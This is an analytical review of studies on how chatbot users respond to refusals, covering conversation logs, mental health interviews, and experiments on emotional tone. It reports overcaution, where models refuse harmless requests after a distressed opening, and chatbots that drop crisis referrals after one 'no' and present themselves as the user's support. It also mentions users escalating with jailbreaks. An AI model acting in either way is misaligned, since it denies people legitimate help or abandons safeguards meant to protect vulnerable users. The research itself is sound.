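Before adjustment, users of Koala-13b, another small model from 2023, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after other kinds of reply. Adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points. People who send riskier prompts tend to write less afterwards whatever the reply, so most of the raw gap would have appeared even without a refusal.

The method still assumes that nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next step. That assumption would fail if a sign of a jailbreak attempt influenced the model but the prediction programs did not detect it. In six of the 13 main cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain away the difference between matched conversations. In the other seven, a weaker factor could do so.

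### Thirteen estimates

Kireyev studied 19 combinations of model and data source, and 13 gave a precise enough estimate to use. Those 13 cover 11 models that people used between 2023 and 2025, all since superseded. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini appear twice, once with ordinary WildChat traffic and once with a sample that Kireyev enriched with risky prompts. Kireyev counted only the risky prompts, even in the ordinary sample.

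The percentages below are worked out from Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors:

| Model and period of use | Would have written again after an answer | Wrote again after the refusal | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version, 2023–24 | 27% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b, 2023 | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
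| GPT-4 Turbo, second version, 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, ordinary sample, 2024 | 18% | 11% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b, 2023 | 29% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, risky sample, 2024 | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky sample, 2024–25 | 15% | 10% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b, 2023 | 11% | 8% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary sample, 2024–25 | 3% | 2% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
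| GPT-4.1-mini, 2025 | under 2% | under 2% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b, 2023 | 7% | 7% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023–24 | 25% | 33% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

In the top seven rows, a refusal clearly cut the share of people who wrote again, by between a quarter and a half. The drop in percentage points was six times as large for the first GPT-4 as for GPT-4o. The proportional drop was less than twice as large (51% against 29%), because GPT-4o's users seldom wrote a second message even when it didn't refuse.

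Most people in these logs stop after one exchange whatever happens. Even with the first GPT-4, about two-thirds of those who got a refusal would have stopped after a full answer. So when someone leaves after a refusal, the refusal is usually not the reason.

Kireyev calls this loss "refusal aversion", but users may leave after a refusal without being annoyed. An answer gives people something to reply to, such as the next scene of a story, and a refusal removes that reason to continue.

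The bottom six rows show no clear effect, but this doesn't show that users didn't mind. With GPT-4.1-mini, re-engagement was already so low that it could hardly fall. For the risky sample with GPT-4o-mini, the interval is wide enough to include a large drop in re-engagement.

Some of the patterns Kireyev sees in the table are weakly supported. The loss shrinks from one GPT-4 release to the next, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but the intervals overlap heavily. Kireyev also uses the gap between two results for the same version of GPT-4o to argue that the effect depends on the users. That is very plausible in general, but this gap could be due to chance.

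Kireyev also suggests that the loss arises only with models trained to refuse, because Llama-13b, which had no such training, shows none. This evidence comes from one model, and the result depends on which replies count as refusals. When Kireyev labeled refusals with a different program, Llama-13b showed a loss of 2.4 points, and Vicuna-13b's loss shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer clear. The other six losses remained.

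The table leaves out three of the most cautious models of their day. Llama-2-13b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, refused 68% of the risky prompts, leaving too few answered conversations for a good comparison. Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude Instant had too few refusals in the data. Without these models, the study can't show how people reacted to a chatbot that refused them all the time.

### The users who kept going

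GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model whose users seemed to write more after a refusal. The estimated increase is 8.2 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 10.3 if each conversation is treated as coming from a different person. But 76% of the conversations came from an internet address that appears more than once, and some people sent the same prompt repeatedly. Many conversations with one user provide much less evidence about people in general than the same number with different users. Allowing for this made the margin of error more than six times as wide, and the interval then included zero.

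Kireyev found other signs that a persistent group produced the increase. In the matched pairs, re-engagement was 7.0 points higher after a refusal. When Kireyev paired each refused request only with an answered one from a different address, the difference fell to 1.9 points and could easily have been zero. In one of the original pairs, the same visitor pasted a jailbreak into two conversations in the same month, abandoned the one in which the model refused, and continued the other.

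After a refusal from GPT-3.5-turbo, 41% of users' next messages were completely blank, compared with 1.3% after an answer from the same model and 5.5% or less after a refusal from any other model in the table. Each blank message counts as re-engagement, even though the sender hasn't changed the subject or made an argument and is most likely just prompting the model to reply again.

By a rough calculation, excluding the blank messages would turn the 8-point gain into a loss of about 5 points. GPT-3.5-turbo would then look much like the other models.

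About 78% of the GPT-3.5-turbo messages that contained words repeated or escalated the refused request, the same share as in the 13 cases combined. GPT-3.5-turbo differed in its share of blank messages and in how heavily the result depended on repeat visitors, since allowing for them widened the margin of error more than for any other model.

### What people write after a refusal

To find out what re-engagement consists of, Kireyev had a language model sort the next message in all 3,046 refused conversations that continued, along with 2,000 that continued after an answer. The table leaves out blank messages:

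| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats or rewords the request | 58% | 83% |
| Escalates, with a jailbreak, manipulation or threats | 20% | 7% |
| Changes the subject | 10% | 8% |
| Objects to the reply without asking again | 8% | 1% |
| Thanks, goodbye or small talk | 3% | 1% |
| Anything else | 2% | 1% |

After an answer, the first row includes ordinary follow-ups, such as asking for a longer version. After a refusal, the first two rows both represent persistence. Most people who wrote again after a refusal were therefore still trying to get what the model had declined to give, and only one in ten moved on to something else.

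The 13 cases contain about 22,000 refused conversations, and 86% of them ended with the refusal. Users visibly tried again in roughly one in nine, if blank messages count as attempts. In about one in a hundred, they objected but made no further request.

The study's labels are a poor guide to how angry people were, partly because the escalation category combines threats with calm role-play jailbreaks. Kireyev doesn't report having people check the labels. The study also didn't measure how often persistence succeeded, though a spot check found that some users eventually got what the model had first refused.

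The mixture of reactions also makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people get a refusal, and 20 would have written again after an answer. Because of the refusal, ten of those 20 leave, and ten others who would have left repeat themselves instead. Twenty people still write again, so the estimated effect is zero, although the refusal changed what 20 people did. Kireyev argues that the table therefore gives minimum figures for the loss of satisfied users, since much of the remaining re-engagement is people pushing back. That seems right for the conversation itself.

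Other researchers have also sorted follow-up messages, though none focused on refusals. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 replies and the messages that followed them, from WildChat and a collection of publicly shared chats. A language model labelled each message as accepting the reply, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.8 times as high after a refusal as after other replies, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 2.1 times as high. When people had come for information, the challenging-to-accepting ratio was 2.9 times as high.

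People who want a fact seem especially inclined to dispute a refusal, perhaps because they see nothing wrong with asking. But the analysis included only exchanges in which the reply contained a claim or recommendation the user could check, so it probably left out many direct refusals, such as a bare "I can't help with that." The labels also don't show whether a user was disputing the refusal or something else in the reply.

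Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than before other messages. People mostly objected to poor answers. These results don't necessarily contradict the findings above, because Liu and colleagues sampled all kinds of conversation, and refusals are concentrated in the risky ones that Kireyev selected. Their classifier also detected only 36% of the messages containing feedback in a test on whole conversations, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

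Developers who want to train models on such messages must decide how to treat anger at a refusal. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a training signal from WildChat users' reactions, counts a negative message after a correct refusal as noise. That is sensible, since a user's wish for a different response isn't evidence that the refusal was wrong.

### Short and long refusals

Kireyev's method compares refusing with answering and treats all refusals alike. As a partial check, the study split the first GPT-4 Turbo's refusals at their median length of 349 characters. Shorter refusals lowered re-engagement by 16.6 points and longer ones by 9.6. This fits the low ratings people give direct refusals, but the intervals for the two estimates overlap, and the model may write longer refusals for different kinds of requests.

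The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose refusals had a median length of 62 characters. Users wrote more than expected after the shorter refusals (+14.3 points) and about as much as expected after the longer ones (−0.3), although both intervals include zero. A one-line refusal may make casual users leave and determined users try again immediately.

Both models' refusals seem quite different from those of today's models. In Li and colleagues' tests, recent models usually gave a moral reason and often supplied an alternative. Users can argue with the reason or reply to the alternative, so both might raise re-engagement without raising satisfaction. Nobody seems to have repeated Kireyev's analysis with such models.

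### Whose conversations these are

Repeat visitors, who complicate the GPT-3.5-turbo result, are common throughout WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that fiction made up 34% of the dataset's English conversations, but only 7.1% when each user contributed a single conversation, because a small number of enthusiasts wrote most of the stories. In Kireyev's data for the first GPT-4 Turbo, 93% of conversations came from addresses that appear more than once.

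Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with data from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They concluded that WildChat over-represents heavy users and doesn't reflect how people typically use chatbots. They also warned that an IP address doesn't reliably identify a person. One person can appear under several addresses, and a whole office can share one. Kireyev's comparison between different addresses may therefore still include some people twice.

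Some of the later data may come from software rather than people. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards because they found many templated prompts, for tasks such as translation, that looked automated. All of Kireyev's GPT-4.1-mini conversations date from 2025, and the 20,690 in the analysis came from only 1,017 addresses. A script that sends a prompt and collects the reply typically wouldn't send a second message, whether the model answers or refuses, which could explain why fewer than 2% of those conversations continued.

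Kireyev warns against applying the percentages to consumer products, and presents the method mainly as something companies can run on their own logs, for about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. A company could misuse the result by making its chatbot refuse less to keep people talking, so Kireyev asks that anyone who reports how much refusals reduce engagement also report the harm they prevent.

### Starting again somewhere else

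A conversation log also doesn't show whether people persist outside that conversation. If Dana closes the chat after a refusal, opens a new one and pastes in her request for a cruel poem, the first conversation is counted as one where she didn't re-engage, even though she asked again in the second.

Users who stop after a refusal may often try again later. In the three largest WildChat cases, between 77% and 84% of the matched pairs came from a single address. In one, a visitor asked GPT-4 Turbo twice within a month whether a much more powerful AI would agree to create a game modelling everything about the Second World War, and demanded a plain yes or no. The visitor stopped after the refusal and continued after the answer. If the refusal came first, that looks more like trying again than giving up.

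Same-user pairs don't explain the loss. When Kireyev compared only pairs from different addresses, the loss for the first GPT-4 Turbo grew from 11.9 points to 27.6, though those pairs were less alike and the sizes aren't directly comparable. But a refused user in any of these pairs could have opened a new chat. WildChat records times and addresses, so researchers could check how often a refused request reappears soon afterwards. Kireyev doesn't report this, so we can't assume that users gave up in the 86% of conversations that ended with a refusal.

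After a refusal, users may also take the request to another company's chatbot, and no single company's logs would show both attempts. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with complete answers from 170 active users, only 18% used just one chatbot, and the average was nearly three.

In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 42% of those who answered the question said a chatbot had refused them at least once. Of the 338 who said what they had done about it, 231 (68%) had at some point tried to get the refused output anyway, and about half of those 231 had tried several times.

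That is far more than the one in nine refused conversations with a visible further attempt, but the figures measure different things. The 68% includes people who accepted nine refusals and contested the tenth, and people who tried again in a new chat. The survey also relies on memory, and people may remember a refusal better if they contested it.

Grosse and Ebert call all such attempts jailbreaking but doubt the word suits most of them. Their respondents chose three motives about equally often: testing the chatbot's limits, entertainment and wanting a particular piece of information. These were the options on the form, so the survey can't show how many people were irritated. Two respondents added their own reasons. One needed a gory scene for a book they were writing. The other said the chatbot had misread the request and added, "I was doing nothing wrong".

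## People refused while seeking mental health support

The survey respondent who was "doing nothing wrong" wrote only one line about the refusal. Ningjing Tang and colleagues collected fuller accounts for *Beyond the Single Turn*, an interview study of chatbot refusals in conversations about mental health.

### Six users and ten professionals

Tang and colleagues began with an online survey in August 2025. They recruited users through Reddit communities such as r/depression and r/ChatGPT, university Slack channels and word of mouth, and professionals through mental health organisations and professional networks. All 53 respondents lived in the United States. Thirty-two used chatbots for mental health support, and 21 were professionals, mostly therapists, psychologists and psychiatrists. Thirteen of the users said a chatbot had refused them, and they described what they had wanted, how it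 replied and how they felt.

Both groups also rated short descriptions of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group found the refusals clearly harmful on average, even though the descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts that were mostly negative.

The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each. Users described how the chatbot had refused them. Professionals picked two or three of six stories from the survey and discussed whether the chatbot had responded well and what they would have done.

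A few remembered experiences can show that a reaction occurs and suggest why, but they can't show how common it is or whether a different reply would have prevented it. People who volunteer to talk about refusals probably feel more strongly about them than most. Tang and colleagues also define refusal broadly, to include any reply that doesn't engage with a request as the user expected.

### Expecting a friend

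The study numbers its users U1 to U6. U2, a man who used chatbots for companionship and therapy, was furious when one wouldn't discuss something: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything." U3 thought of the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him during an online conflict. U1 has a disability and talks to ChatGPT partly to save her energy for the people in her life. She said that without it she would be "more alone and more sad".

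These reactions partly fit reactance, since U2 and U3 had expected the chatbot to help. But both also felt let down by someone on their side, which isn't part of the theory.

Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal. One professional tells all her patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Another suggested something like a medicine label, listing signs that the chatbot has started to do harm.

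### Being misread

U5, a man over 65, told a chatbot that one drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt unsupported and watched, because he was no longer sure what "they" would do with the information. U6, who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide, was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her, "I can't break curses for you." It offered to talk about fiction instead, which she found insulting.

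In both cases, a chatbot refused something the person hadn't asked for. Both people had a good reason to write back and correct the mistake, but the study doesn't record whether either did.

The professionals would have asked a question first. In one story, a chatbot had refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. A therapist understood why, but said she would ask what the person hoped to get from it. She imagined someone whose landlord would accept the drug as rent. If a clinician learned that, they could help with the rent without helping to find the drug. Another professional said that clinicians assess suicide risk in steps and become more concerned if the person has a plan, the means to carry it out, or a previous attempt.

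U5 wanted something similar from a chatbot: "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" He recognised that people can lie in answer to such a question, and said that some safeguards have to be built in. But asking a man what he meant about getting tired after a drink would carry little risk.

### Hard and soft refusals

Users distinguished "hard" refusals, which openly decline, from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. U1 felt ashamed the first time she got a hard refusal, but she came to prefer them because she could tell what had happened. She said soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but to regular users they are "camouflage". She is only one person, but her experience is a reason to be cautious about the high ratings for partial compliance.

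Either kind of refusal could feel like abandonment. U2 said it was like losing a friend, and a therapist worried that a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

Users preferred refusals that blamed the system. One user, U1, liked a message from the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This wording is kind, but it is misleading if the model could discuss the topic and its maker has decided that it shouldn't. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) suggests a more honest wording: "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."

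### A number to call

Many refusals end by recommending a doctor or a crisis line. U5 felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. U1 was wary of 988, the US suicide and crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she knew a call could bring the police to someone's home. She also found advice to take a walk outside insensitive to disabled people.

The professionals generally supported referrals anyway, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's advice. One admitted that giving someone only a phone number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested giving the person a choice by asking which of two crisis services they would rather use.

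A larger survey suggests that the interviewees' irritation may not be typical. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) covered 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Among those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help, 98% thought it should do so, though people may approve of referrals in general and still resent a particular one.

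But people who got more of these suggestions were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Those whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer more often were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, perhaps partly because they had someone to contact. About a fifth of participants used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional, and giving them a phone number doesn't address that fear. One worried that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

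### What people did afterwards

Tang and colleagues report what happened later for only three of the six users:

| User | What the chatbot wouldn't do | What the user did | What the user obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U2 | Keep talking about a subject | Got angry, then accepted the refusal | Advice to seek help, which he later valued |
| U3 | Help during an online conflict | Accepted the refusal | No help that the study records |
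| U6 | Give the guidance she wanted | Moved from ChatGPT to Gemini | Some guidance, less deep than she wanted |

U2 later decided that ChatGPT "did the right thing" and wished he had listened earlier without getting angry. He called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The study doesn't report whether he went to either.

U3 told himself that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe", but he "still felt like nobody could help". Both men accepted the refusal, but accepting it made only one of them feel better.

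U6 got some help from Gemini after ChatGPT declined her request. Gemini couldn't go as deep as she wanted, but she said "at least it could guide me somehow". The study doesn't record what she asked Gemini or whether ChatGPT had a good reason to decline, so it isn't clear whether she got around a useful safeguard or a mistaken refusal.

None of the published accounts describes someone rewording a refused request, although Kireyev found that most people who wrote again after a refusal did this. Six interviews could easily be too few to turn up an example, or people may not think it worth mentioning. Ni and Yang quote users in earlier research who had to "fight with AI to get empathy", which sounds as if they kept trying.

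*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. One grew frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", then gave up and went to sleep without calling. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. However, 20% went on to seek professional care, 18% talked to a friend or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested.

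### Repairing the relationship

Professionals also upset people by setting limits. One told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed when a professional has to tell someone else about a suicide risk, and some decide to say nothing more. But the professional is still there the next week and can try to rebuild the trust. Ni and Yang similarly argue, in a paper without new data, that a clinician who intervenes in a crisis keeps the relationship going, while a chatbot may end the conversation.

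The interviewees proposed ways to provide some of that continuity. One clinician suggested that a chatbot could offer a list of services and later ask which ones the person had called. The clinician thought this would work because users wouldn't want to disappoint a chatbot they were close to. Companion apps exploit the same attachment when they plead with users to stay, though here it would serve the user. Another professional suggested that the chatbot ask permission to pass on a phone number so that a human could call. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it easier to message an emergency contact or call a hotline, perhaps with a button.

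Tang and colleagues showed all the interviewees six design recommendations from the survey, which may explain some of the agreement between users and professionals.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users escalated or stopped when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word. It recommends acknowledging the person's point of view and offering a next step. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues wrote instructions that make a model do roughly this, with a gentle refusal, a coping step, a referral and a hopeful closing. Another model scored the replies to 500 risky prompts, and the instructions raised the average from 72 to 92 out of 100. But the scoring rewarded psychological techniques and referrals, which the instructions had asked for. The study also didn't test the replies on people in distress, so it's unknown whether they would feel less abandoned or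 do anything differently.

### When a safeguard gives way

If ChatGPT had dropped its safeguard when U2 got angry, he might never have got the advice he later valued. Chatbots that do this whenever a user is upset may fail the people the safeguards are meant to protect.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how readily chatbots drop one safeguard, the recommendation to seek outside help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then declined each recommendation with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Each conversation continued until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times.

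Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Eight of the 17 stopped recommending it after a single "no" in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten "no"s. In each of the five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Because the chatbots differ so much, a user who dislikes one chatbot's referrals can easily find another that drops them.

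The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help again, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. More worryingly, chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The conversations were scripted and used the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add, so the results may differ for real users.

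Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank six possible replies to a message about suicide. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or connected them to a human. That preference was weaker among people with such thoughts and almost disappeared among those with two or more signs of high risk. Asking users what they want therefore wouldn't settle how firm a chatbot should be, because following their preferences would weaken referrals most for the people clinicians most want to refer.

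How helpful users find a chatbot is also a poor measure of its safety. Participants with recent suicidal thoughts found chatbots about as helpful as other participants did, but reported more harmful behaviour, such as chatbots encouraging something dangerous or discouraging them from talking to other people.

Still, a chatbot could ask what makes calling difficult instead of repeating a phone number or giving up on it, much as the therapist would have asked about the methamphetamine. In Nepal and colleagues' test, chatbots urged the user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 173 of those.

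## What anger, blame and praise get from the model

U2 got angry with ChatGPT, but it still wouldn't continue the conversation he wanted. Other users may have had more success with anger, but it's hard to tell from conversation logs whether the anger was the reason. A better test is to randomly assign people an emotion to express and compare what the model gives them.

In July 2025, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (*How Human Is AI?*, 2026) recruited 200 employed Americans who supervised other people at work. Each did two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate.

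### A statement about a dangerous toy

In the first task, participants imagined working in public relations for a toy company. One of its toys had led to health complaints, and the authorities were investigating. Participants had GPT-4o write a public statement of about 400 words, then asked it twice to improve the statement.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a tone for those two requests. One group expressed anger at the first draft. Another blamed the model and said it should feel ashamed of its answer, and a third praised it and encouraged it to feel proud. The neutral group avoided expressing emotion.

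Four raters scored how much the statement had improved since the first draft, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially). The results cover 131 people, about 33 per group, after the researchers excluded 64 who hadn't asked for the statement as instructed and a few others.

| Tone | Average improvement | Difference from neutral | Chance of so large a difference if tone had no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
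| Praise | 3.70 | +0.86 | 0.7% |
| Anger | 3.53 | +0.69 | 3.6% |
| Blame | 3.32 | +0.48 | 26% |
| Neutral | 2.84 | | |

The neutral group did worst, although its difference from the blame group could easily be due to chance. The three emotional groups scored too close together, for groups of this size, to show that one emotion works better than another. The results don't show that anger works and blame doesn't, since those two groups were only 0.21 points apart.

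Praise had a moderate effect. If the grades roughly followed a bell curve, a statement from the praise group would show more improvement than one from the neutral group about two-thirds of the time.

Bernays and colleagues suggest that models respond to emotional language much as people do because they learn from human writing and human feedback. Another possible explanation is that the emotional groups wrote more useful requests. Someone told to be angry has to find something to be angry about. "You haven't even apologised to the parents!" identifies something to change, while "Please improve the statement" doesn't. Praise could help in a similar way by showing which parts to keep. The result held when the researchers adjusted for message length, but messages of the same length can differ in how specific they are.

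The grading also has weaknesses. It measured change since the first draft, and a thorough rewrite probably looks like more of an improvement than a few careful edits, even if the final statements are equally good. The researchers didn't tell the raters which group each participant was in, but the raters apparently also checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion, so they had probably read the angry and admiring messages.

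GPT-4o readily writes company statements, so the experiment tested how well the model helps and couldn't show whether anger makes it more willing to help.

### Whether to warn the customers

In the second task, participants asked GPT-4o for advice on a dilemma. Telling every customer about the toy could destroy the company and 200 jobs, while keeping quiet would put the public at risk. After the first answer, participants again replied twice in their assigned tone. GPT-4o itself then scored the answers, with the groups hidden, for how much they emphasised public safety and how much they emphasised the company's interests.

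In the detailed results, answers to angry users put less emphasis on public safety than answers to neutral users (2.65 against 3.36), and answers to blaming users put less emphasis on the company (1.08 against 1.78). The paper's abstract instead reports that anger reduced the emphasis on the company and blame increased the emphasis on the public. According to the discussion, praise brought out stronger moral principles, but the detailed results don't show this either.

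One of the scores also can't be right as described. An average of 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5 means that nearly every answer scored 1, so the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, could be at most about 0.6. The paper gives 0.99. Either GPT-4o gave some scores below 1 or the figures contain a mistake. The overall differences between the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this task is poor evidence that a user's emotion changes a model's moral advice.

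### What people then wrote to Jamie

After the two tasks, participants replied to an email from Jamie, a subordinate who admitted forgetting a critical test on a new product. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious" and excluded the 19 replies that contained it. After these and other exclusions, 151 emails remained.

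Two raters scored the emails for hostility and disappointment from 1 to 5. People who had blamed GPT-4o averaged 2.08 for hostility and 2.78 for disappointment, compared with 1.21 and 1.61 for people who had praised it. Even the blaming group's emails were fairly mild on average.

The comparison is between blame and praise, so blaming the model may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. Bernays and colleagues report no clear difference from the neutral group, and none for people who had expressed anger. Participants had also just spent four messages playing a part the researchers had assigned, and some may have stayed in it. People who choose to insult a chatbot may react differently from people told to do it. The result is therefore a hint that rudeness to a chatbot can carry over to people, at least for a few minutes.

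### Swearing and unsolved problems

Real users aren't told to express emotions, and they usually have a reason for being angry. In November 2026 the company Searchable published an analysis of 8 million messages that Americans had sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over the previous year. It compared complaints that contained swearing with calm, clear corrections.

Chatbots resolved 31% of the complaints with swearing by the end of the conversation, and 41% of the calm corrections. They never fixed the problem in 35% and 24% of cases respectively. Both sets of figures come from a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Чому не варто лаяти чат-боти та як агресія погіршує відповіді ШІ*, which doesn't explain what happened in the remaining cases, about a third of each group. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, gives resolution rates of 24% with insults and 35%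 without. Those are probably the never-fixed figures, swapped between the two groups and mislabelled as resolution rates.

Searchable runs an analytics platform, so the study also advertises the kind of work the company sells. The comments in the Ukrainian report came from its heads of content and digital PR. The analysis may still be sound, but the press reports don't cover how Searchable decided a problem was resolved, or whether anyone checked those decisions by hand.

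The figures don't prove that rudeness makes a chatbot's answers worse, because people may swear more when the problem is hard, and chatbots fail more often on hard problems however people talk to them. 24 Канал nevertheless presents the figures as proof, and the American radio station NEWStalk 870 similarly tells readers in *Are You Mean To Your AI Chatbot?* that a chatbot's performance gets worse if they are mean to it.

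Suppose that the model's mistakes come in two kinds. It eventually resolves 51% of the easy ones and never fixes 13%. It resolves only 21% of the hard ones and never fixes 46%. In this invented example, swearing makes no difference to any of these rates, but two-thirds of the complaints with swearing are about hard mistakes, compared with one-third of the calm corrections:

| | About easy mistakes | About hard mistakes | Resolved | Never fixed |
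| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 complaints with swearing | 100 | 200 | 51 + 42 = 93 (31%) | 13 + 92 = 105 (35%) |
| 300 calm corrections | 200 | 100 | 102 + 21 = 123 (41%) | 26 + 46 = 72 (24%) |

These totals match all four of Searchable's percentages, even though swearing had no effect. Swearing could look harmful even if it helped. If it raised the chance of resolution by five percentage points for both kinds of mistake, the chatbot would resolve 108 of the 300 complaints with swearing, or 36%, which is still below 41%.

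This may not be what happened, but Searchable's figures can't rule it out. The two groups of messages probably also differed in other ways. People often swear after several failed attempts, when the model has to process its earlier wrong answers along with the latest message. They may also be closer to giving up, which leaves the model fewer chances to get it right. The calm messages in this comparison were also clear. With or without a swear word, "The total is wrong because you counted March twice" will probably help more than "this is garbage".

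Searchable's own advice fits this reading fairly well. According to NEWStalk 870, Searchable recommends telling the chatbot exactly what went wrong and skipping any preamble, polite or rude.

Bernays and colleagues found that angry users got more improvement than neutral ones, which seems to contradict Searchable. Their result is better evidence of cause because they assigned the emotions at random. But their participants were asking for a better draft of something already acceptable, and the neutral ones had no particular mistake to point out. Anger could easily lead to a more thorough rewrite of a press statement without helping to correct a wrong sum.

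Searchable's data are also of little use for studying refusals. 葉 reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed ignored instructions, wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood requests, while only 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Even 8% may be higher than the share of replies that are refusals, since Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of replies in two older logs were refusals. But mistakes probably account for most of the difference between users who swear and users who stay calm, and what helps someone correct a mistake may not help someone whose request for a poem was refused.

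### The same request with a distressed opening

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested every request twice so that differences in difficulty between requests wouldn't skew the comparison. They took 512 requests from public safety tests, half harmful and half harmless, and put a sentence or two about the user's feelings in front of each. The calm version of a request might begin, "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced," and the distressed version, "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed."

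The researchers wrote 48 such pairs of openings so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrase. A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated how distressed the user seemed on a five-point scale, and the distressed versions scored 2.73 points higher on average. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, neither evaluator thought the opening changed what the user wanted or whether the request was harmful.

Miao and colleagues tested two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with about eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They used half of the requests to study how refusals arise inside the models and the other half, which included 128 harmless requests, to measure the effect.

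Llama refused 17% of the harmless requests after a calm opening and 21% after a distressed one. Qwen's refusals rose from 6% to 23%. Llama's increase is only about five requests out of 128, which is weak evidence by itself, but Qwen's is about 21 requests.

Qwen's figure depends partly on what counts as a refusal. The researchers also sorted the replies to distressed users by whether they answered the request, and Qwen left only 18 of 128 requests (14%) unanswered. In 61 of the other replies, it acknowledged the user's distress and then answered.

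In one example, the user asked for a fictional story whose main character uses heroin. Qwen wrote the story when the user opened calmly, but when the user mentioned "powerful anxiety", it declined and recommended a healthcare professional or a support group. When asked how to construct a fictional narrative that resembles a deception, Llama gave the calm user a list of tips and told the distressed user to consider seeing a mental health professional.

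Miao and colleagues treat these refusals as mistakes because the request is equally harmless in both versions. That seems right for the storytelling tips. The heroin story is more debatable, since a very anxious person who asks for such a story may be at greater risk than a calm person, and a careful human writer might hesitate too. But a referral alone may not help that person much. U5, who got only a referral after mentioning how tired a single drink made him, felt unsupported and watched.

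The study did not test the requests without an opening about the user's mood, so it can't show whether distress made the models more cautious or calm made them less cautious. Either way, the description of the user's mood changed the models' responses, even though it was irrelevant to most of the requests.

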